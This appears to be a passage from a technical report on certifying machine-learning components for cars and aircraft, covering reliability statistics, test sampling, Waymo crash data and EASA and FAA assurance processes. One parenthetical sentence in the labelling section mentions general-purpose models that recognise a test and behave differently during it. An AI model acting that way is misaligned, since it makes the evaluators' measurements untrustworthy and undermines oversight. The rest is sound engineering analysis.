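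In practice, IEC 61508 is closer to aviation than these figures suggest. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the safety function has a reliability target, yet developers do not have to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. Developers follow recommended development methods instead. The two researchers know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated this, though they believe it should be routine.

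They also warn against the way some companies try to do it. In their example, a client has logs showing 100 million hours of an operating system without a failure of the relevant function, and wants to use it at SIL 3. The arithmetic asks for only 30 million. But the calculation is valid only under strict conditions:

- Each result must depend on the current input alone, or the software must return to a known state between runs.
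- The probability of failure must stay constant.
- The record must include every failure.
- Inputs must occur with the same frequencies in future use as in the record.

An operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started, so each run from start-up to shut-down counts as a single, very large input that will probably never recur. Some software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software's past record can't be used to predict how it will perform. Software can also have hidden dependencies. One developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

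Specialists still disagree about how much to rely on statistical evaluation. Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that failure figures are important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a principle of British safety law. He shows that engineers can obtain such figures in at least one meaningful case but doubts that they always can, so he does not expect standards to require them. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk.

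Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* looks for a bound on accidents that does not require ultra-reliable software. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, his method accounts for external protection against accidents and for developers correcting software after it fails. Such correction is harder to account for with a neural network, since retraining it to correct one error can introduce others.

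A frozen image network that carries nothing over between images meets one of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions better than an operating system does, because its answer depends only on the current image. The other conditions are harder to meet. Someone has to notice every pedestrian that the detector missed, including those the car did not hit. The streets where the car will drive must also have the same mixture of people, weather and light as the streets in the record, and a new city or a change of season is enough to alter that mixture.

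## What test statistics can show about a learned component

Developers usually score a detector per image, but a safety target limits accidents per hour or per mile. To estimate the accident rate from per-image scores, engineers need to know how errors on single images combine into a failure to brake, and how often the car meets someone it could hit.

### From frames to encounters

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of ten in a row is

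(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

If a detector's misses are fully correlated across ten frames, so that it misses either all ten or none, the probability that it misses all ten is 10⁻³. The score per frame would be the same if the misses were independent.

Suppose also that the car meets two pedestrians an hour who depend on it to brake. The rate of fatal crashes among human drivers can serve as a target. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in four American urban areas, excluding motorways. That is one involvement per 45 million miles, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour.

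| How the misses occur | Probability of missing all ten frames | Missed encounters per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | Far below it |
| The detector never sees one pedestrian in 100,000; its other misses are independent | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 36 times too high |
| Fully correlated | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 3,600 times too high |

The comparison assumes that every missed encounter is fatal. If only one in ten were fatal, the detector could miss ten times as many encounters and meet the target, but the last two rows would still be above it.

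Which row applies depends on why the detector misses people. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. The paper treats such errors as independent if rain or snow causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because the surface stays the same from frame to frame. A pedestrian's surfboard also stays the same, so misses caused by it would not be independent either.

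Whether missed detections cause a crash also depends on the software between the detector and the brakes. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker retains objects between frames. It drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so scattered misses are harmless but a run of 14 is not. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar pattern from simulations of one car following another. Once the system detected the car ahead about 75% of the time, detecting it more often prevented no further collisions, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A developer who raises a detector's score from 99% to 99.9% by removing scattered misses may therefore not reduce the accident rate.

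### Deriving a score from a safety target

Pai works in the opposite direction, from the safety target to the score. He starts with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system. Missing a no-entry sign at an airport is a minor failure condition, and the tree allots it 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so he halves this to get a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

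The network gets 12 frames in which to see a sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On this calculation, a network that misses one frame in ten is good enough.

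Pai concedes that successive frames from a moving aircraft are not independent, but argues that engineers may still use the formula to set requirements as long as they verify those requirements on realistic, correlated sequences. The argument holds only because he also keeps a requirement on the whole taxi operation. A network that missed every frame of every tenth sign would meet the requirement of 0.1 per frame, yet the system would fail 500 times as often as the limit allows. The score per frame is a reasonable design goal, but the evidence for safety has to come from complete taxi operations. About 15,000 operations without a missed sign would support the limit with 95% confidence, which is a realistic amount of testing for a minor failure condition.

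### Thirty thousand encounters

By the 3/t rule, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. Each encounter counts once, however many frames the camera records.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, already contains this kind of test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example, an emergency braking system that must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The same rule, with kilometres in place of hours, gives the distance the car must drive without braking wrongly. If it brakes wrongly, the system fails the test, and the engineers may have to modify it and must start a new test. They cannot extend the failed test, because each extension would give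 a bad system another chance to pass.

Even good detectors often fail such a test. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 30,000 has a third of the miss rate the claim allows, but only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one miss, but they then need about 47,000 encounters.

Engineers can save effort by splitting the failure rate into how often the triggering situation occurs and how likely the system is to fail when it does. For example, they can count pedestrians on ordinary drives and test the detector separately on recorded encounters. If they have 97.5% confidence in each figure, they have at least 95% confidence in the product. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the amount of driving. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests. This negative result is more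 credible because a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Continental, which would gain from shorter tests, funded the work.

Even a successful test on 30,000 encounters falls far short of showing that the component matches human drivers. At two encounters an hour, one miss in 10,000 means 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed encounters per hour. Testers would need about 11 million encounters without a miss to reach the human drivers' figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, if every miss is again treated as fatal.

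### What the sample has to be like

All these calculations assume that the test encounters resemble those the car will have in use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines the true failure rate by weighting each input by its probability of occurring. Nobody fully knows those probabilities for city traffic because it is so varied. Testers therefore use the share of test cases that fail, which treats all the cases as equally likely.

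A miss rate measured in testing can be far from the rate in use if the conditions differ. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. If 5% of the test encounters are at night, the expected miss rate is about 6 in 100,000, which is within a limit of one in 10,000. But if the car is used as a taxi and 40% of its encounters are at night, the rate is about 41 in 100,000, four times the limit. Testers can correct for this if they know the share of night driving and have enough night cases, but they can't correct for a condition they never thought to record.

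The test set must also be independent of the training. If developers randomly divide the images from a single drive between training and test data, the test images will be nearly the same as those the network trained on. The test set also becomes less independent when developers retrain a network after each disappointing result and test it again on the same images, because they end up selecting the version that happens to suit those images. The encounters must also be independent of one another. Thirty thousand encounters with the same few hundred commuters at one crossing provide much less information than thirty thousand independent encounters.

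Test statistics remain valid only if the environment stays the same after the test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several ways it may change, some of which start inside the vehicle. A camera mounting may wear and begin to vibrate, or a software module may report a temperature in Fahrenheit to another that expects Celsius. For slow changes, Pai proposes stating the period over which engineers expect the inputs to remain stable, and claiming a failure probability for that period only.

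Wrong labels can hide exactly the errors that matter. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, about 30 people are missing from the labels of 30,000 encounters, while the claim under test allows the detector to miss only three. The people whom labellers overlook are probably also hard for the detector to see, and when both miss the same person, the test counts the result as correct. Burton and Herd add that labelling errors may affect some classes of input more than others. (General-purpose models that recognise a test and behave differently in it break a further assumption, which hardly arises with a pedestrian detector.)

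### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a guarantee of a different kind. The generalisation error of a network is its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution as its data, and a generalisation bound limits how far this can be from the rate that developers measure. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, a tolerance ε and a permitted probability δ that the guarantee is wrong, it requires

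n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For the runway signs, Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the margin between 0.124 and 0.1, and obtains 26,393 samples. That is feasible, but the number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. A tolerance of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take 184 million samples, about 6,000 times as many as the test without a miss. Hoeffding's inequality needs this many samples because it holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution, and does not use the fact that the errors are rare. Pai calls the figure pessimistic and suggests less demanding methods.

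The inequality in this form applies to a network that developers fixed before they saw the samples, so it suits a fresh test set. The training data determined the network, so a guarantee based on that data needs a bound that holds for every network that training could have produced. The simplest way to get one is to replace 2/δ with 2N/δ, where N is the number of possible networks. Ten million parameters of 8 bits each allow 2 to the power of 80 million networks. With Pai's tolerance, the developers would then need about 190 billion images. This is the crudest bound of its type, and refined ones can be much tighter, but a separate test set is usually an easier way to get a useful figure.

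A tighter bound would not solve the sampling problem either. Burton and Herd point out that the formal conditions for such guarantees, including independent samples and the same distribution in training and use, often do not hold in practice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers cannot ensure that road conditions will resemble the test conditions, they can have the car check whether they do. Out-of-distribution detection methods identify inputs unlike those a network was trained on. They serve the same purpose for images as the range check that protects a fuel curve. A car that detects an unfamiliar scene can slow down, rely on other sensors or stop. Developers can also use these methods before release to find gaps in their data.

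Hodge and colleagues distinguish three cases using a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the reader may not have learned it because too few training images show it. The reader may also fail on a sign that was in the training data because the developers' training settings gave the best overall score but worse performance on that sign. This last case is probably the hardest to detect for a monitor that compares inputs with the training data, since the sign resembles that data.

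The benefit of a monitor is easy to calculate if its detection rate is known. Suppose 1% of encounters are of a kind absent from the tests, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 among them. These encounters alone contribute one miss per 10,000 encounters overall. A monitor that catches 90% of these misses in time reduces this to one in 100,000. But the 90% is itself a test result, based on the unfamiliar inputs that somebody managed to collect. False alarms can also cause accidents by making the car brake or stop needlessly. If they occur in 1% of ordinary encounters, a car with two encounters an hour will have one about every 50 hours.

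### The crash record of driverless cars

Operators of driverless taxis can count crashes directly instead of estimating accidents from results on individual frames. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest such record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and calculated as if the human figure were exact.

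| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The mileage is thus enough to show a large reduction in crashes with serious injuries, at least for the five areas combined, but not for every city separately. Waymo's figures for Atlanta show a 100% reduction, though human drivers would have had only about two such crashes in the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

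For deaths alone, Waymo considers its mileage still too small to establish a difference from human drivers. At the human rate from Teoh and colleagues' data, the fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes. If it had been in two, regardless of fault, the 95% interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the human figure of about six.

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, so their study is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis. They read the reports of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and for nonfatal injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The result for pedestrians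 is inconclusive because it rests on a single crash, which gave a ratio of 0.24 with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance.

Both comparisons have limits that more miles will not remove. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than those figures and still be less safe than an attentive driver. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, which left fewer people to injure, although this cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own. The result therefore describes a series of systems, and it applies to a new version only if that version is no worse than its predecessors.

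The record also covers the whole vehicle, including its several kinds of sensor, conventional software and remote staff, so it does not give an error rate for any learned component. A well-designed car with a mediocre detector could have the same record as a poorly designed car with an excellent one.

The public cannot make even this comparison for other operators. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates. This can reveal a weakness, such as a high share of collisions while turning, but not whether the cars crash more or less often overall.

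### Reliability engineering with a harder sampling problem

Statistical certification uses the same mathematics for a learned component as for a pump, and the SOTIF standard applies this mathematics to whole driving functions, with or without a neural network.

In aviation, however, assigning a failure probability to a learned component is a real change. Aviation software has an assurance level but no failure probability, and Pai notes that fault trees conventionally contain only hardware failures. Pai adds a neural network's insufficient performance to the fault tree as an event with a probability. This extends reliability engineering, without changing its methods, to a part of the aircraft from which regulators had excluded it.

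Learned components make it much harder to sample test conditions. A pump's failure rate depends on a few measurable factors, such as load, temperature and age, but a detector's depends on everything that may appear in front of the camera. The failure rate of conventional software also depends on its inputs, but engineers can supplement the tests by reading the code.

Much of the statistical evidence about severe accidents arrives only after the decision it should inform. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version is ready, and later checks that process against its crash record. Other operators start with a few cars and limited confidence, then use accident-free miles to justify a larger fleet. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites work on this "confidence bootstrapping" by Bishop and colleagues, who regard it as inevitable and propose a statistical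 method for limiting the risk to the public while the fleet grows.

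## Learning assurance in European aviation rules

Crash records and test statistics describe finished systems, but aviation regulators also ask how developers built them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed account of what to ask about machine learning. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The learned component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen before, and be robust.

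EASA's definition of learning assurance takes much of its wording from the definition of development assurance, which refers to errors in requirements, design and implementation. EASA replaced these with errors in the learning process and added performance, generalisation and robustness. The additions are needed because a network can perform badly even when nobody made a mistake, and only a performance requirement limits that problem. The pedestrian detector, for example, recognised only 97% of people carrying large objects.

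EASA publishes concept papers, which are not rules, to show applicants what it is likely to expect. In the meantime, it uses them as a basis for conditions on individual projects.

### Origin in the Daedalean projects

EASA developed the process behind the definition with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software based on neural networks. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes their two joint projects. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020, used a camera system for landing guidance as its example, and produced the W-shaped process. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft, and focused on moving a network from the training computer to the aircraft without losing performance.

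The regulator designed the process together with a likely applicant. This probably made the steps more practical, but it is not independent evidence that they make networks safe. Cima and colleagues mention successful trials on other aviation applications, but in 2024 EASA still described operational experience with its guidance as limited.

### The machine-learning constituent

Conventional practice divides an aircraft system into items of software and hardware, each with its own requirements. EASA adds a layer called the AI/ML constituent between the system and its items. In a traffic detector like Daedalean's, this constituent would contain the network, the program that crops and scales the camera image, and the program that converts the network's output into positions. The joint standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting has almost the same concept, the machine-learning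 constituent, and treats it as a single entity for assurance.

Engineers need this layer because the requirement to "detect other aircraft" applies to these programs together, not to any one of them. Changing how the first program scales the image can ruin the network's performance even if the network itself is unchanged. The existing standards still apply above and below the constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new layer to the one that aviation added for integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer. Adding a layer therefore has a precedent, but the activities in this one are new.

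### The W-shaped process

EASA's W-shaped process runs through the usual V-shaped development process twice. In the first V, developers define requirements, prepare data, train the model and test it. In the second, they convert the trained model into on-board software and test the result.

| Step | Existing activity it mirrors | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Passing system requirements down to software | Requirements on training and test data |
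| Operational design domain | Recording operating conditions | Ranges for what the sensor delivers, such as blur |
| Data management | Quality control of aeronautical data, in part | Evidence that the examples are complete and representative |
| Training | Design and coding | Parameters that no person chose |
| Verification of the trained model | Requirement-based testing | A limit on the error for unseen inputs |
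| Conversion | Coding and compiling | Evidence that the learned performance survives |
| Verification on board | Integration testing | A final check on how the team used its data |

**Requirements.** Suppose the traffic detector must report 95% of light aircraft within 3 km in daylight. (The figures for this detector are invented.) Developers derive this requirement from the system's requirements and experts review it, as they would for conventional software. EASA also wants requirements for detecting inputs outside the intended conditions and for recording data in flight. Some requirements emerge only later. If the team discovers during training that an aircraft must be at least 12 pixels wide for the network to detect it, the team must tell the safety engineers, because this limits the range of the whole system. Developers of conventional software have the same duty for requirements they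 add during design.

**Operational design domain.** The system's operational domain specifies ranges for altitude, speed and weather. The constituent's operational design domain refines it and adds conditions that matter only to the network, such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera mounting. Its ranges may be narrower. For example, an aircraft approved for flight in rain may carry a detector that works only in dry air, so the rest of the system must work without it in rain. Occasionally a range is wider, because examples from beyond the limit improve the network's performance within it. Developers must link each condition to the corresponding one for the system. This preserves a form of traceability, but the links lead to conditions and data rather than to the network's parameters. Werner and colleagues complain that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains,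 and propose their own framework.

**Data management.** Developers write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labels and integrity, starting from a list in the existing standard for aeronautical data. They then split the data into separate sets for training, for choosing between models during development, and for the final test. Completeness is harder to check. One method EASA suggests is to divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the examples in each. With five conditions, each split into ten ranges, there are 100,000 boxes, so a million images could be enough for ten in every box. With ten conditions there are 10 billion boxes, and a million images would leave at least 99.99% of them empty.

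This count is the W's closest equivalent to structural coverage, because it shows which conditions no example covers. But the boxes represent only the conditions that someone wrote down, whereas a coverage tool can list every line of code. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify all the possible image backgrounds. Its research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, concluded that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually much expert judgement.

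Completeness can also conflict with representativeness. A data set is representative if its examples occur in the same proportions as in operation. If one encounter in 1,000 is with a hot-air balloon, a representative set of 10,000 encounters has about ten balloons, which is very few to learn from. A team that adds 500 more balloon encounters makes the set more complete but less representative, and must correct for the extra balloons when it calculates an overall error rate.

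**Training.** The team first chooses the type of network, the performance measures and the training software. These choices correspond to planning and design in conventional software, and training takes the place of coding. As with code generators, EASA expects developers to qualify the training software if they want credit for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on that software as little as possible and verify the frozen model.

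To verify the trained model, the developers run it on the test set, which they must not have used to choose or tune it. Cima and colleagues correct the first project's report, whose wording suggested that developers could go back and forth between training and the test set. EASA's objectives also require a quantified generalisation bound and evidence that the model still works under small disturbances and in unfavourable conditions. Separate objectives cover explainability.

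**Conversion.** Engineers compress the model and translate it into software for the aircraft's computer, following the existing software and hardware standards. Following these standards cannot by itself show that the converted model still performs as it did after training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers can assess this only after integrating the model into the wider system or software.

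Engineers measure the converted model's execution time and memory use on the on-board computer, as for any program, and repeat the accuracy test. An independent check then establishes whether the team used its data properly throughout and whether the data match the requirements. The process then returns to conventional system testing. If the maker later changes the on-board computer, it has to work out which of these results still hold.

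### The joint standard and its limits

ED-324 / ARP6983 turns much the same process into an industry standard. Its first issue would go no higher than level C, so an applicant could not use it for a function that the hazard assessment rates at level A or B.

EASA set the same limit for aircraft in its concept paper, because experience was lacking and some ways of showing compliance at the highest levels did not yet exist. For models trained on unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower level for one part because the system's design protects against that part's errors, but EASA does not allow this for learned components. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, the draft standard extends one level higher than the concept paper.

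In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2025. A first ballot at SAE International, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The reports with worked examples and supporting information are not due until June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without them for six months.

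A regulator must still recognise the standard before compliance with it counts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will do so only if the standard covers both aircraft and air traffic management, keeps its full scope from requirements to integration, and reflects practice across the industry. EASA's main worry was that the standard would come too late for the agency's own rules.

### The AI Act and EASA's proposals

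The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives those rules a deadline of sorts. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, but it applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation (EASA, 2026), so aviation rules have to take account of the Act's requirements.

EASA first planned to add a new part, "Part AI", to the binding aviation regulations. Its *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), from a meeting with national authorities, shows that by November 2025 the agency had dropped this plan in favour of "detailed specifications", a form of soft law. It wanted more flexibility and to spare the industry having to comply with the broader Act alongside aviation rules. Cyprus objected that the rules could be out of date by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the work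 and was issuing special conditions for current technology in the meantime.

The proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI at EASA's Levels 1 and 2. These levels describe how much a system does without a person, and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions, and at Level 2 it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it.

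Ryan reports that EASA had not responded to the comments by September 2026, so nobody outside the agency knew how it would change the proposal. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 that would bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Until that appears, aircraft equipment makers have draft general specifications but no settled rule on how to apply them to their products.

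EASA's technical guidance has meanwhile moved on to harder cases. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. It also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", where the person using the system may be at a remote location or not present during the operation (EASA, 2026). The joint standard leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue, so EASA is drafting guidance on it well ahead of the industry committee.

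*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, mefby's (2026) blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, also reports that a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall, though never where failure would be catastrophic. If the summary is accurate, this departs further from existing practice than the W does, because assurance levels have so far not reflected the accidents a system might prevent.

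### Whether the confidence is equivalent

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Europe's measures aim for confidence in safety "equivalent to that achieved under conventional processes". This equivalence is hard to test directly because nobody can quantify the confidence that conventional processes give. One can still compare how the two kinds of process affect a product.

Equivalence is plausible for the conversion step and the programs around the network, because developers follow the same standards as before. It is in doubt for data and training. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the joint standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The standard's original title, which EUROCAE (2026) still uses in its annual report, supports that reading because it begins with "Process Standard".

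A programmer who corrects a line of code can see why the program is now better, but a team that fills an empty box with 50 images cannot say in advance how much the network will improve. Two training runs on the same approved data can also produce networks with different errors. The documents on data and training would be identical for both, so they cannot show which network is safer.

But the W also requires developers to test the model itself, once after training and once after conversion. The committee describes its draft as performance-based, and these tests would show which of two networks from the same process is better. The FAA's objection is therefore too strong if it implies that learning assurance certifies only a process.

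The tests also depend on much of the data management. A measured error rate can be trusted only if the labels are correct, the examples are representative and the test set is independent. That is true under any theory of how data shape a network. EASA should therefore be strictest about the test set, but its concept paper suggests that low-criticality applications might share some data between the training and test sets. Sharing data would make the measured error rate less reliable in the same applications from which regulators hope to gain experience.

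Requirements on the training data are harder to justify in this way. If a network passes a sound test, gaps in its training data may matter only under conditions that the test also missed. Nobody listed those conditions in the operational design domain, so checking the training and test data against that list will miss them in both sets. Researchers could investigate part of this by training some networks on data that meets a particular objective, such as a minimum number of examples per box, and others on data that does not, then comparing their errors on independent data. EASA says that MLEAP evaluated methods for representativeness, generalisation and robustness on complex aviation cases. That helps developers meet the objectives, but it does not establish how much each one reduces dangerous errors in service.

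The limit to levels C and D makes this gap easier to accept, although EASA gives other reasons for the limit. At level C, a large test programme could demonstrate the permitted failure rate directly, and the process mainly has to make that evidence credible. No test programme is long enough to do this at level A, so confidence would have to come from the learning process, and nobody has shown that the process can provide it.

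## Certifying a neural network under existing American rules

EASA wrote guidance first and expects projects to follow it, while the FAA asks companies to bring real projects, start with functions that can do little harm, and work out the evidence with the agency as they go. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European strategy top-down and the American one bottom-up. One of the American projects, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, is the best practical evidence that existing rules can accommodate a learned component.

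### What the roadmap keeps

In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA applied its principle of keeping existing methods except where they are inadequate, and its conclusions varied by layer of certification.

| Layer | The FAA's expectation for frozen models |
|---|---|
| Regulations on aircraft systems and equipment | Adequate |
| Method for assigning assurance levels | Usable as a starting point |
| Guidance on developing software and complex hardware | Not adequate |
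| Turning the finished model into code or a chip | Conventional methods, perhaps with some adaptation |

The regulations in the top row are performance-based. They require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and they leave the method to the applicant, which is why they remained in force when software arrived. But rules that don't specify how to build a system can hardly conflict with a new way of building one, so we can learn little about neural networks from the fact that these rules have lasted.

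The FAA considers the guidance in the third row inadequate because learning breaks the links between a requirement and the numbers that implement it. An engineer can still trace the code to the model and show that a given line multiplies the numbers the model specifies, but can't show why those numbers are right for the requirement. The agency therefore treats the trained model as a mathematical function that needs new methods of assurance, and the implementation of that function as "entirely traditional".

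The FAA states more bluntly on its *Technical Discipline* web page, updated the same week, that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The preceding sentence is about systems that keep improving in service, so the statement may not be about frozen networks.

### Issue papers

Where published guidance does not settle a question, the FAA and an applicant can write an issue paper, which records how that project will show compliance. Issue papers are routine. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) includes 3D-printed parts, composite structures and head-mounted displays among the subjects that need or may need one. It also includes sensor systems that monitor an airframe for fatigue damage. The FAA says the current practice for validating ordinary inspections "may not be adequate" for these systems, and it has reached a similar conclusion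 about using existing software guidance for neural networks.

Issue papers are thus part of the existing rules, but they are used to agree on methods that the published guidance lacks. Two people may therefore be describing the same issue paper when one says that a network fitted existing rules and the other says that it needed new methods.

### The cruise-level network

Collins's function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests the best altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead. Because the pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, the function is at level D, the lowest level with any assurance requirements.

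Collins chose the function because it was easy. A chart of possible applications in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) puts "optimal flight level" in the corner with the lowest complexity and criticality. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told an industry panel that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path.

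By Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, Collins began with a white paper that covered:

- the network's architecture, its intended use and the conditions in which it is meant to operate
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

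Collins worked with the FAA for over a year, and they agreed on a method of compliance, which they recorded in an approved issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The issue paper sets out how Collins may show compliance but does not approve a product.

The FAA did not relax the rigour it required just because the network was only one part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that new learned algorithms "can be certified under existing processes" if applicants supply enough data and analysis. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, the applicant, so this is partly the applicant's own assessment.

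### Why level D was easier

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains how a network can meet every DO-178C objective that applies at level D. Engineers train the network during system design and give the finished model to the programmers, who treat it as their low-level requirements and turn its arithmetic into code.

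Traceability then breaks between the high-level requirements and the model. DO-178C's objectives for levels A to C require low-level requirements to be accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level ones. Dmitriev and colleagues consider the traceability objectives unachievable for a model that people cannot understand. These objectives do not apply at level D, where developers only have to test the software against its high-level requirements. They can do this with a neural network as well as with any other program.

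Cofer similarly describes level D software as a black box and says the guidance contains "nothing related to unintended function". He suggests that even at this level a network would need some extra evidence, such as its training data and basic architecture. The agreement between Collins and the FAA did not repair the broken links, because it concerned a level at which nobody has to check them, even for conventional software.

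*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to level C, where the objectives do apply. It treats the trained networks as the low-level requirements and tests them to show that they comply with the high-level ones. Because the argument for compliance depends so heavily on these tests, someone also has to verify that the test cases are correct. Testing may satisfy the wording of the objective, but the evidence covers only the tested images.

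### Small networks and cameras

Low criticality is one route to certification, and Cofer sees low complexity as another. He thinks a network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, might qualify even for level A. Its developers would have to use formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour.

Dense testing is realistic for a function like the cruise-level one. If it has six inputs and testers try 20 values of each, there are 64 million combinations, which a computer running a million a second would finish in about a minute. Engineers can round the inputs to the tested values, as in ACAS Xu, so that the network never receives an untested combination. They can also check every answer against the conventional algorithm, which supplies the right one.

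Formal methods can find kinds of errors that level D does not require anyone to look for. Cofer and two colleagues applied a verification tool to a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, as it should, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

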